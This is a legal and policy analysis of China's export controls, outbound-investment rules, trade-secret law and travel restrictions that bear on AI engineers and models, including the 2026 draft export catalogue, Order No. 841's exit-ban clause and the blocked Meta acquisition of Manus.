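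The main AI entries date from August 2020, when the ministries added five technologies to the restricted part:

- speech synthesis
- AI interfaces that people can talk to, including speech recognition
- automatic scoring of spoken language
- automatic marking of exam papers
- personalised recommendations based on data analysis

Many observers linked the last of these to TikTok, whose Chinese owner was then under American pressure to sell it. Some older entries cover Chinese-language processing, such as recognising handwritten characters. The July 2025 revision, the latest before the 2026 draft, added battery and lithium technologies but no AI technologies.

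The catalogue's item numbers begin with the year the entry was listed, but a control within an entry, including one on AI, can be much newer. In July 2025, for example, the ministries added five lithium-extraction technologies to an entry whose number begins with 08, for 2008.

No entry in force mentions large language models, model weights or the methods for training them. A model that only handles text can probably be exported without a licence under this catalogue, but one that also generates speech might include restricted speech technology, and the lab would need a licence for at least that part.

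### What the October 2026 draft would change

This gap may soon close. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), Announcement No. 48, proposed 23 AI additions to the catalogue, covering large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

Reports describe three kinds of AI technology whose export the draft would prohibit. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists large models trained on China's core data, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. In a statement accompanying the draft, MOFCOM's spokesperson named a third, technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so companies would need a licence to export it.

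An industry researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) summarised the approach as prohibiting "core" large models and restricting "important" ones. The Data Security Law uses the same two terms to classify data, and for core data the link is explicit. A model trained on core data therefore could not be exported legally, whatever its capabilities.

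Other models would be restricted because of their capability or size. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) names the main targets in its title, and Chan reported a threshold of two trillion parameters. If licensing depends on a ranking, a model's status could change whenever a competitor releases a better one. A size threshold is easier to apply but would miss smaller models that perform just as well.

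MOFCOM's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves abroad from China. Running a restricted model on servers in another country would count as an export. This effectively covers the weights, because running a model on a server requires copying them to it. Training methods that belong to a listed technology would probably be covered too, but this is an inference from the draft's broad headings.

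Under the draft, selling access to a model over the internet would not count as an export, and neither would installing a lightweight version on a customer's device. Officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a July Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but the draft did not include such limits.

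Some exports of restricted AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which the spokesperson said would let companies export almost as soon as they report. These exports include releasing technology as open source, running a Chinese company's own computing centre abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would need no licence.

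One part of the announcement took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue is in force. Companies must register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports they had started but not finished. They have to register if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner or controller. MOFCOM can also order registration in other cases. Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology, what it will be used for and its price.

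Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and nothing in the announcement requires them to wait for permission after they register. ChinaTechNews therefore overstated the process when it called the October registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax an "approval". Still, MOFCOM learns from registrations which labs plan to send what abroad, and it could use that information to intervene.

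### Sending engineers abroad

Order No. 837, the State Council's regulations on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that Article 13 bars investors from transferring prohibited technology, or restricted technology without permission, by:

- sending technicians abroad
- organising staff to work abroad
- giving technical guidance across the border
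- arranging cross-border training

The same article applies to goods, services and related data. Lawyers at Han Kun regard these as common ways to disguise exports of controlled technology. Reed Smith (2026), an international law firm, notes that the earlier rules on outbound investment did not cover such activities.

An engineer's move abroad violates Article 13 only if the move transfers technology, services or data that China already prohibits or restricts. Since the catalogue in force does not name language models, posting a language-model engineer to a foreign office is usually not a violation. That would change for engineers working on listed models once the October draft becomes final, because their knowledge would become a controlled export. This would not require an amendment to Order No. 837.

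The article also concerns people who invest abroad, so it does not directly cover an engineer who resigns and joins a foreign company. It may cover one who leaves to start a company, because under the order, individual residents count as investors and investment includes indirect ownership, financing and guarantees.

Article 15 adds a security review for foreign investments that affect or may affect national security, but leaves the review's exact scope to later rules. An investor who makes a prohibited investment, skips a required approval or refuses to cooperate with a review can be fined up to 10 percent of the investment and banned from further foreign investment for one to three years. Responsible managers can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. A travel ban may be more serious for the individuals involved. According to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026),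 Order No. 837 and the September border regulations together provide an explicit legal basis for stopping people from leaving over technology exports.

### Sharing technology with foreigners inside China

In October 2025, MOFCOM's Announcement No. 62 required a licence to provide certain technology to foreign organisations or individuals, inside China as well as abroad. The requirement covered technology provided through teaching, joint research, consulting and employment.

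The announcement covered only rare-earth technology, such as mining, separation and magnet manufacturing, not AI research. MOFCOM suspended it in November 2025, during a trade truce with the United States, until 10 November 2026. Unless the ministry extended the suspension, it has applied again since that date.

The Export Control Law similarly treats a Chinese citizen or company providing a controlled item to a foreigner as an export, and does not expressly require the item to cross the border. The 2001 technology regulations define an export as a transfer from inside China to abroad, and the October 2026 draft follows that definition. Explaining a training method to a foreign colleague in Beijing is therefore probably not a technology export under the catalogue, though it may become one if the colleague takes the method abroad.

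### Trade secrets

Under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, information is a trade secret if the public does not know it, it has commercial value, and its owner has taken suitable measures to keep it confidential. Rules on protecting trade secrets that took effect on 1 June 2026 list data, algorithms and code as information that can qualify. This makes it easier for a lab to show that its training code is protected, though the Supreme People's Court had already included all three in guidance to judges in 2020.

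A lab whose trade secrets leak can sue or complain to the market regulator, which can impose fines of up to 5 million yuan. Since 2021, stealing, buying or illegally providing trade secrets for a foreign organisation or person has been a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. Prosecutors can prove the basic offence without showing serious circumstances, which they must show when the recipient is Chinese.

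Trade-secret protection does not stop a competitor from using a method that it discovers independently or works out by taking apart a lawfully obtained product. In a 2009 case involving seaweed exports, the Supreme People's Court also held that the knowledge, experience and skill employees build up at work are part of who they are, and that employees can use them freely after leaving, except where they contain the employer's trade secrets. An AI researcher who changes jobs would therefore be free to use much of their tacit knowledge, but not a former employer's specific unpublished training method.

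An employer can go further with a non-compete agreement, but Chinese labour law caps these at two years and allows them only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality.

### An example: moving a codebase and five engineers to Singapore

Suppose a Beijing lab wants to open a subsidiary in Singapore in December 2026. It plans to send its chatbot's training code and five engineers who know how to run the code. The lab has no state secrets. The code includes a speech-synthesis module and a test set of conversations from 30,000 users, some of whom discuss their health. The lab's largest model is on the October draft list.

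To set up the subsidiary, the lab needs to complete approval or filing procedures with China's planning agency and MOFCOM, and register the foreign-exchange transfer. Order No. 837 also allows a security review if the investment may affect national security. Because the detailed criteria are still missing, the lab cannot know in advance whether it will face one.

The speech module in the lab's code probably needs an export licence under the 2020 entries, which would take about nine weeks plus the time to sign a contract with the subsidiary. The lab could avoid this by leaving the module in Beijing. If the rest of the code contains technology on the draft list, licensing it to the subsidiary requires only registration for now. Once the final catalogue takes effect, the lab would need an export licence for any part still listed as restricted. It might qualify for an automatic licence if the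 subsidiary runs its own computing centre, but it is unclear from MOFCOM's statement whether automatic licensing covers a complete training codebase.

Assuming enough users mentioned their health, the test set contains sensitive information on more than 10,000 people, and sending its conversations to Singapore would require a security assessment, which takes more than eleven weeks. Deleting the conversations from the copy for Singapore takes an afternoon, but the lab would still have to check the code for logs and other data that officials have designated as important.

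If the lab sends the engineers to Singapore, the staff exemption covers the personal records that the subsidiary needs to employ them. Under Article 13, the lab may not use the engineers to transfer the speech technology without a licence, even if they carry no files. The rest of their knowledge is unrestricted until the draft becomes final. After that, the lab may need a licence for their work in Singapore as well as for the code. The engineers have no general duty under these rules to ask permission before travelling.

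Export controls can still apply to code stored on a server in Beijing if engineers can open it from Singapore. Xie and colleagues advise AI companies to check whether foreign teams can access domestic systems, model parameters or research environments. A weekly video call in which Beijing staff explain how to fix failed training runs could also count as technical guidance under Article 13 if it involves restricted technology.

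**Selling the subsidiary or losing staff.** If a foreign company later buys the lab's technology or takes control of the lab, the lab must register the change while the interim rule is in force. The government may also intervene in other ways, as it did when it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. If an engineer joins a competitor in Singapore, the lab can take action over copied code or a secret training method, but it has a much weaker claim to the engineer's own skill, such as sensing when a training run is about to fail.

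## Travel approval, passport collection and exit bans

None of the rules on secrets, data or exports gives officials a general power to make engineers at commercial AI labs get permission before flying to a conference. Yet since early 2025 newspapers have reported that some of these engineers need permission to travel and that others have handed their passports to their employers. Later articles often treat travel approval, passport collection and exit bans as one policy. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, for example, described a demand for passports as "in practice, an exit ban applied informally."

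Travel approval rules, passport collection and exit bans can all keep an engineer in China, but they differ in who can give permission to travel, whether a border officer will stop someone who tries to leave anyway, and whether there is any decision to appeal.

### Three different controls

| | Prior approval | Passport held by an employer | Exit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Everyone in a category or on a list | Staff whom the employer selects | One named person |
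| Who decides | The employer or its superior body, for officials and secret-related personnel; unnamed "relevant authorities", for private AI staff | The employer, sometimes on official instructions | A court, an investigating body, the immigration authorities, a provincial government or a State Council department |
| Legal basis | Personnel rules for officials; the State Secrets Law for secret-related personnel; nothing published for private AI staff | Personnel rules for officials; at most the employee's consent in a private company | The Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012, and other laws and regulations |
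| How long it lasts | As long as the person stays in the post or on the list, plus any cooling-off period | Until the employer gives the passport back | Six months to three years on some grounds, no fixed limit on others |
| How to challenge it | Usually only within the organisation | A complaint to the police | Administrative review or a lawsuit; for a court's ban, an application to the court |

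China enforces travel approval for officials when they apply for a passport. Under rules from 2003, government bodies and state-owned companies give the police a list of their senior staff and others in sensitive posts. Anyone on the list who wants a passport for private travel needs a letter of consent from their employer, which often keeps the passport between trips.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that travelling without an employer's approval, or failing to hand back a passport, is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers enforce a travel restriction only if a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration service. An employer's approval does not protect anyone from an exit ban.

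An AI engineer who needs approval to travel could therefore probably board a plane without it if she still has her passport and is under no exit ban. She might lose her job for doing so, or officials might ban her from leaving again once she returns.

Collecting passports prevents travel more effectively than requiring approval, but it has a weaker legal basis. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to hold another person's passport unlawfully. Courts, prosecutors, the police, state-security bodies and supervisory bodies may take the passport of someone involved in a case they are handling, but the law gives private employers no such power. A company that collects passports therefore depends on its staff to hand them over, and they may not feel free to refuse. An employee could ask the police for help, but they are unlikely to give it if local officials wanted the passports collected. Reporting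 the passport lost to get a new one would mean lying to the immigration authorities, who can deny travel documents or exit to people who make false statements.

Exit bans have the clearest legal basis. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law bars several groups from leaving the country, including criminal suspects, people who have not finished a sentence, people a court has told to stay because of an unsettled civil case, and some people with earlier border offences. Its fifth item bars anyone who may endanger national security and interests, if a State Council department decides to stop them.

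China does not publish a total number of exit bans. In 2023 Reuters searched the Supreme People's Court's database and found that cases mentioning them had increased eightfold between 2016 and 2022. Most were civil cases. The researchers Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen counted 128 foreigners whom China had stopped from leaving between 1995 and 2019. Neither figure measures how often officials use exit bans to protect technology, and the database would not include bans that never come before a court.

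### Order No. 841

In July 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council's regulation on exit and entry, Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September. Most of its 19 articles deal with warnings about dangerous destinations, false visa applications and the agents who help people with paperwork, and have little to do with engineers. The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), does not mention technology.

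Article 4 provides for three kinds of exit ban on Chinese citizens and ends with the technology clause. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with a translation.

| Conduct | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the border illegally or getting travel documents by fraud, if the person has served administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
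| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after the person returns |
| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security | MOFCOM and other State Council departments | Not stated |

The technology clause applies only if a person has broken a rule and the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Reuters left out the first condition in the opening sentence of *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), which described a ban on citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security." Song and Guan insist that a violation is required, and conclude that officials may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation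 or employer.

MOFCOM could bar an engineer in Beijing from leaving China if he sent speech-synthesis code to a foreign subsidiary without the necessary licence and the ministry thought the transfer might endanger technological security. The clause would not apply to a colleague who knows a valuable training method but has not passed it on, because she has broken no rule.

Both conditions are still fairly easy to meet. Possible danger is enough, so officials need not show that harm occurred. The clause also does not require a prior conviction or fine, whereas the ban for border offences applies only after detention. The words "or other" could bring in more rules, such as those on data security, which Song and Guan expect officials to read together with the order. If MOFCOM's October 2026 draft becomes final, its new AI entries will widen the range of possible violations.

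The missing time limit may matter most to the person concerned. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper, points out that this kind of ban has no limit, unlike the two others in Article 4. An official could argue that the ban should last as long as the technology remains sensitive. For an AI method that might be a year, but Article 4 does not require MOFCOM to review the case then.

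It is less clear how much power the clause adds. Article 12 of the 2012 law already let State Council departments stop anyone who might endanger national security and interests from leaving the country, whether or not they had broken a rule. The new clause is narrower on paper, and mainly gives MOFCOM an explicit role and connects exit bans to the export rules. The consultancy Trivium, in a note quoted by ABC News, took the order as a sign of how serious China is about stopping transfers of technical knowledge. That seems a fair reading, since the government spelled out a power it could largely have claimed already.

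### Notice and appeal

Article 6 requires the authority that imposes an exit ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to challenge it. Song and Guan write that this notice must come before the restriction, but Article 6 does not specify which comes first. Only the immigration service has to be notified promptly.

The authority may also skip the notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". This exception could be very broad in technology cases. MOFCOM would already be acting on a perceived danger to industrial or technological security, and it could easily conclude that an explanation could affect national security too. Border officers tell the traveller only what the authority's instructions contain, so someone might learn of a ban at the airport and go home without knowing who imposed it.

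A person can appeal an exit ban under general administrative law, normally by asking for a review within 60 days. When a State Council department imposed the ban, the same department conducts the review. If it upholds the ban, the person can sue or ask the State Council for a ruling, which is final. This procedure is hard to use without knowing the reasons for the ban.

### Who has reason to worry

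Shortly before the order took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China tried to calm fears that the order would make travel harder. In an online post described by ABC News, the agency said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities and do not affect ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. This is probably true for most travellers, and it matches the text of Article 4. But the assurance covers only the order, and the reported approval rules may still stop an AI researcher from travelling to a conference, which is also a legitimate reason to travel.

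Taiwan's government remained concerned about the rules. China regards people from Taiwan as Chinese citizens, so in its view Article 4 could apply to a Taiwanese chip engineer who visits Shanghai. According to Reuters, Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, told reporters that the rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal foundation, and he singled out the language on export control. His claim overstates the change for exit bans on security grounds, which have had a statutory basis since 2013. His claim that the order gives officials more discretion is better supported.

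A second passport has also become less useful for leaving China. The country does not recognise dual nationality, and a citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one, though some people keep using both sets of documents. Article 3 of the order lets officials demand electronic data to check an applicant's identity and reasons for travel, and Song and Guan expect officials to compare passport use, travel history and household registration across databases. Article 10 forbids visa agents from helping officials, military personnel and certain others obtain foreign nationality or residence unlawfully.

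As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone being barred under the technology clause. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that MOFCOM has not used the clause, because it was less than three months old and Article 6 lets officials stay silent. The reported exit ban on two founders of Manus came before the order, which suggests that officials did not need the clause to stop people over a technology deal.

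Companies may react to the order before officials enforce it. Song and Guan advise them to make travel part of export-control compliance, with stricter checks before departure for core technical staff and a review when someone plans to join a foreign competitor. They list AI among the fields that need particular attention. Engineers may soon have to ask their company's legal department before a trip, even if officials don't know who they are. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from a government approval rule.

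### Early 2025: advice to stay away from the United States

*The Wall Street Journal* published the first of the main reports at the end of February 2025, citing people familiar with the matter. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters summary, says Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. They also discouraged executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting American allies unless they had to. Those who went anyway were to report their plans before leaving and brief officials afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met.

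GZERO Media (2025) added that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province. The number of people warned is unknown. The White House and China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The *Journal*'s sources said officials had two main fears, that experts would reveal confidential information and that the United States might have executives detained as bargaining chips, as officials believed had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada. The second fear is unrelated to keeping know-how in China. It would also explain why the advice focused on the United States and its allies, even though an engineer can reveal a training method just as easily in other countries.

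The report gave two examples of cancelled or declined travel. An unnamed founder cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Liang's is the weaker example because Timsina's summary does not connect his decision to any official advice.

### March 2025: passports at DeepSeek

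About two weeks later, the news site The Information published *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, by Osawa and Liu. Citing three people familiar with the company, they reported that DeepSeek executives had forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. Two other people told them that the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders.

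NDTV repeated the report that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave the country without approval. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this, or how many people it affected. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, so the number cannot have been large.

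Osawa and Liu attribute the restriction to the company's executives. Officials may have asked for it, especially since the province was screening investors at the same time. But DeepSeek also had its own reasons to keep its researchers at home, since it had just become famous and competitors had a strong incentive to recruit them. The report is decent evidence that a private AI company restricted travel, but much weaker evidence that the state told it to.

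### May 2026: approval before each trip

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported a more formal restriction by the state. Government agencies had told some start-up founders, researchers and executives that they needed approval before travelling abroad. ThePrint's copy of the report names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies involved, but does not name the agencies.

Bloomberg's sources said the authorities chose people by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. A junior researcher with a rare skill might need approval when her manager does not. Some private-sector engineers had already been reporting their travel plans, but did not necessarily have to wait for approval. If both accounts are right, officials went from giving advice and collecting travel plans in 2025 to requiring permission in 2026, at least for some people.

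Bloomberg could not establish how many people the rule covered, how senior they were or which roles officials might add. ThePrint's text also does not include how people apply, how long an answer takes, how often officials refuse, or what happens to someone who travels without asking. Without an approval rate, we cannot tell whether the rule keeps engineers in the country or mostly gives officials a record of their trips.

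The Next Web's article on the same day shows how the three controls get mixed up. It credited Bloomberg with reporting that top researchers at private companies had to surrender their passports to their employers. ThePrint's copy of the Bloomberg report mentions passport collection only as a known practice for Communist Party officials and executives of state-owned enterprises. The Next Web also dated the start of the DeepSeek controls to 2026 instead of 2025. It gave no source for its claim that the affected group was growing to "several thousand researchers", so that number is not reliable enough to use as an estimate.

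### September 2026: spouses and children

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that the approval rule now also applied to some families. According to 黃, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission even for short trips, because officials regarded the executives' work as vital to national security. Agencies had recently explained the wider restrictions to well-known start-up founders and heads of companies in strategic fields, and planned to add more people over time.

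*중, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a short Korean summary, gives the same account without Bloomberg's caveats. Neither summary mentions a response from the government or a company. It is also unclear whether "children" includes adults, and whether a son or daughter already studying abroad would need permission to leave again after a holiday at home.

If Bloomberg's report is accurate, the rule for relatives is most likely meant to make it harder for the executive to emigrate, because few people will leave for good if their family has to stay behind. This is an inference, since its sources did not say so, as far as the summaries show. It fits the reported rule better than fear of a leak by the relatives, because a spouse usually does not know how to train a language model.

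No major new report on the approvals seems to have followed by early December. The four reports come from three newsrooms, and all rely on anonymous sources. They describe different measures, so none confirms the details of another. Still, within about a year and a half, three news organisations with their own sources found officials or employers limiting the travel of leading AI staff, and it is unlikely that all three were wrong about that.

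### Older restrictions on officials and specialists

The Chinese government used such controls on other groups before it turned to AI. Bloomberg's May report mentions restrictions going back years on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives at state firms. Reuters reported in 2023 that civil servants and employees of state-linked enterprises faced tighter limits on private travel and more questions about their foreign connections. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Ministry of Commerce had asked rare-earth companies for lists of staff with technical expertise, out of concern that they might reveal secrets abroad.

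The rule on families has a partial precedent. Song and Guan explain that some officials have to report when a spouse or child moves abroad, gains foreign residence or takes a foreign nationality. But reporting a relative's move is a much lighter duty than asking permission for a relative's holiday.

These older restrictions mostly apply to people who work for the state or handle its secrets and could have known about the rules when they took the job. The rare-earth lists are more like the AI approvals, because MOFCOM was apparently looking for people with particular knowledge, regardless of who employed them. If so, the approach to AI staff extends something officials had already tried in another industry where China has a lead to protect.

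### Which law could justify the approvals

The State Secrets Law is the most obvious possible legal basis for the travel controls, but its travel rule covers only people in secret-related posts, not their relatives. Bloomberg's sources said officials picked out individuals by their importance, whatever their post.

Order No. 841 is even less likely to be the legal basis for the approvals. It took effect almost four months after Bloomberg first reported them, and its technology clause applies only to people who have broken a rule. Song and Guan write that the order does not introduce a completely new system of exit approval. Articles that present it as the legal basis are therefore probably wrong, although officials could use the order against someone who breaks the export rules during a trip.

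The fifth item of Article 12 in the 2012 law fits better. A State Council department could decide that an engineer's departure might endanger national security and interests, impose an exit ban, and then lift it for each trip it approves. This would work as an approval rule that border officers could enforce, and it would let officials choose people one by one. But the department would need a separate decision for each person, including spouses and children, and would have to argue that a child's departure might endanger national security and interests. Under a requirement in force since September, it would also have to give each person written notice unless an exception applied.

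The government could also use the 2003 rules on officials' passports, by adding private AI staff to the lists that employers send to the police and then refusing a passport to anyone without a letter of consent. This would stretch the rules considerably, because they concern people who work for the state, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done it.

Officials may also be restricting travel without invoking any particular law. A private AI company in China needs the government's goodwill for licences, contracts, computing power and a stock-market listing. If an official calls its founder and asks that certain people clear their trips in advance, the founder is unlikely to ask which law requires it. Such informal requests would explain why no agency has published the rule, and why Bloomberg's sources describe people being told about it in person. They would also leave the engineers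 without a formal decision to appeal.

Informal pressure, perhaps with Article 12 as a fallback, seems the most plausible explanation on current evidence. A written notice to an engineer, or a credible report of border officers turning back someone who had not asked for approval, would help settle the question.

### What other countries do

Other governments also worry about engineers taking valuable technical knowledge abroad, but they mostly restrict the transfer of technology rather than travel. A company may need an export licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, even within the United States. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China. An American AI researcher without a security clearance does not need government permission to go abroad. People with clearances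 must report private foreign trips, and those who work for the government generally need approval.

The State Department can revoke the passport of someone whose activities abroad seriously damage national security. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1981, in the case of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had been exposing the agency's personnel.

Japan also licenses transfers of sensitive technology, and since May 2022 its rules have covered some recipients who live in Japan but are under strong foreign influence. Its foreign minister can refuse a passport to someone likely to seriously and directly harm the country's interests. Like the American power, this depends on what a particular person might do, and AI engineers have no standing duty to ask permission to travel.

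Taiwan has the closest equivalent to the Chinese approvals. Under a 2022 amendment, people who work on "national core key technologies" with substantial government funding need permission to visit mainland China during the work and normally for three years afterwards. Going without it can bring a fine of 2 million to 10 million New Taiwan dollars. Engineers can look up the rule before accepting a government-funded project, and it doesn't restrict travel to places such as Japan or the United States.

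South Korea relies more on contracts. A company with designated strategic technology can sign an agreement with a specialist, with the specialist's consent, that limits moves to foreign competitors. If the company suspects a leak, it can ask the government for the specialist's travel records. The justice minister can also ban people from leaving the country if their departure might harm national interests or the economic order.

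That power resembles the one in China's Order No. 841, which also lets officials withhold notice for reasons of security or a criminal investigation. But a South Korean ban of this kind lasts up to six months unless the minister renews it, and the person has ten days after being notified to object. If officials withhold notice to protect an investigation, they must disclose the ban once it has lasted more than three months.

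## The blocked sale of Manus to Meta

In March 2026, four months before the State Council issued Order No. 841, Chinese officials reportedly told two founders of the AI company Manus that they could not leave China. The officials were reviewing Manus's sale to Meta, and in April they prohibited it. Manus had already moved to Singapore and the sale had closed, so the government was ordering the parties to undo a finished deal. The usual term, "blocked", is slightly misleading for this reason.

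### From Beijing to Singapore

Manus makes an *agent*, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its chief executive, Xiao Hong, had earlier built tools for the social media platform WeChat. His next company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, was started in 2022 and operated from Beijing and Wuhan. The Wire China (2026) found in corporate records that the founders set up a Singapore company in 2023, under a parent company in the Cayman Islands. The agent came out about two years later, in March 2025.

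A month after the launch, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The US government was the first to object. According to the Miami Herald's *China's Meta backlash renders Manus Model ‘officially dead'*, a Bloomberg report that relies partly on unnamed sources, the US Treasury investigated whether the investment broke American limits on funding sensitive Chinese technology. It asked whether Communist Party officials had visited Manus's offices and whether the agent ran on Chinese models. The scrutiny held back Manus's plan to train a small model in-house from Chinese open weights. Costs rose, and the founders began looking for a buyer.

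In July 2025 Manus moved staff from China to Singapore. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that it also laid off others in China. Bloomberg's sources said the move alarmed Beijing, but officials eventually accepted it on condition that Manus keep close ties to China's AI industry. If so, officials knew about the move, but the founders may have broken an understanding with them by selling to Meta.

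Manus, which by then had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, announced the sale on 29 December 2025. The companies never published a price, and press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) reported Meta's assurances that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. Those assurances would have helped in Washington but are unlikely to have pleased the officials in Beijing who had just asked for close ties.

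### Which authority did what

| Date | What officials did | Rules they cited | Rules they could have cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Reportedly accepted the move to Singapore, with a condition | None reported | Rules on technology exports and outbound investment |
| 8 January 2026 | MOFCOM announced an investigation of the sale | Rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and acquisitions, all in general terms | The same |
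| March 2026 | The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, questioned two founders, who were then told to stay in China | Foreign-investment rules for the questioning; none reported for the travel restriction | Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law |
| 27 April 2026 | The NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the sale and ordered the parties to undo it | "Laws and regulations" | Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment |

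MOFCOM's January statement only listed the rules it would check the acquisition against. The Standard's *China to assess, investigate Meta's acquisition of AI startup Manus* quotes MOFCOM's spokesperson as promising an assessment, and no authority has since announced that Manus exported a restricted technology or sent important data abroad.

The April order was a single 54-character sentence that gave no reasons. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* notes that it did not name Meta. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) describes the target as the "Manus acquisition project". The word "project" may mean that officials were reviewing the technology and the team together, wherever the shares were registered, but one word is weak evidence for this.

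Most of Manus was beyond the reach of these authorities by the time they acted. They could not seize shares in a Singapore company, search Meta's servers or order engineers home from Tokyo. They still had power over the original Beijing company, where engineers had built the first version of the agent and in which Xiao held 28 percent in early 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. They could also pressure the Chinese investors who had sold to Meta. Meta had advertising revenue to lose, because Chinese exporters buy a lot of its ads even though China blocks its social networks. The founders would also be within the authorities' reach if they visited China.

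### The founders' trip to Beijing

According to OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*, a summary of a *Financial Times* report, the NDRC summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing in March. Three people with knowledge of the matter said officials questioned the founders about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules by the group's Chinese companies. Two of the three said the founders then learned that they could not leave China during the review, though they could travel within the country.

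*The Wall Street Journal* described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal exit ban. If that is right, border officers had no order to stop Xiao from flying to Singapore, but few people would try to leave just after the state planning agency had questioned them.

The government neither confirmed nor denied the reports. A foreign ministry spokesperson was "unaware" of the matter, according to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), and MOFCOM gave a similar answer a week later. In October, the Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported that Xiao was no longer under *biankong* (边控, "border control"), the usual term for an order to stop someone at the border. The restriction on him may therefore have been formal after all, or become formal after March, unless the newspaper was using the term loosely.

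No report gives a legal basis for the exit bans. The review measures allow authorities to order a deal undone and to mark a company's credit record, but they don't provide for exit bans. The NDRC is a State Council department, so it could have used the national security ground in Article 12 of the 2012 law. To do so, it would have had to decide that letting the two software entrepreneurs leave might endanger national security and interests.

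### A lawful review or pressure on the founders

State-affiliated media defended the order on legal grounds after it came out. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* translates much of this defense. The Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021, cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China. A foreign buyer must file for review before taking "actual control" of a company in a sensitive field, such as important information technology or other key technologies. Owning more than half the shares counts as control.

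Shen Ziying, a Chinese lawyer who specialises in security reviews, told an account affiliated with the state broadcaster that Manus clearly fell into such a field and that neither company had filed. On this view, reviewers may disregard a company's Singapore registration if its technology, staff and data came from China. The commentary adds that a security review can judge the whole deal, whereas export and data rules apply only to particular parts of it.

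Officials may have chosen a security review because it did not require them to show that Manus's technology was on the export-control list. The technology-export catalogue then in force covered little of what Manus did. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks the sale raised serious concerns under the export rules, but only to the extent that the technology was listed (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). The order is therefore better described as the result of a foreign-investment review than as enforcement against an illegal technology export.

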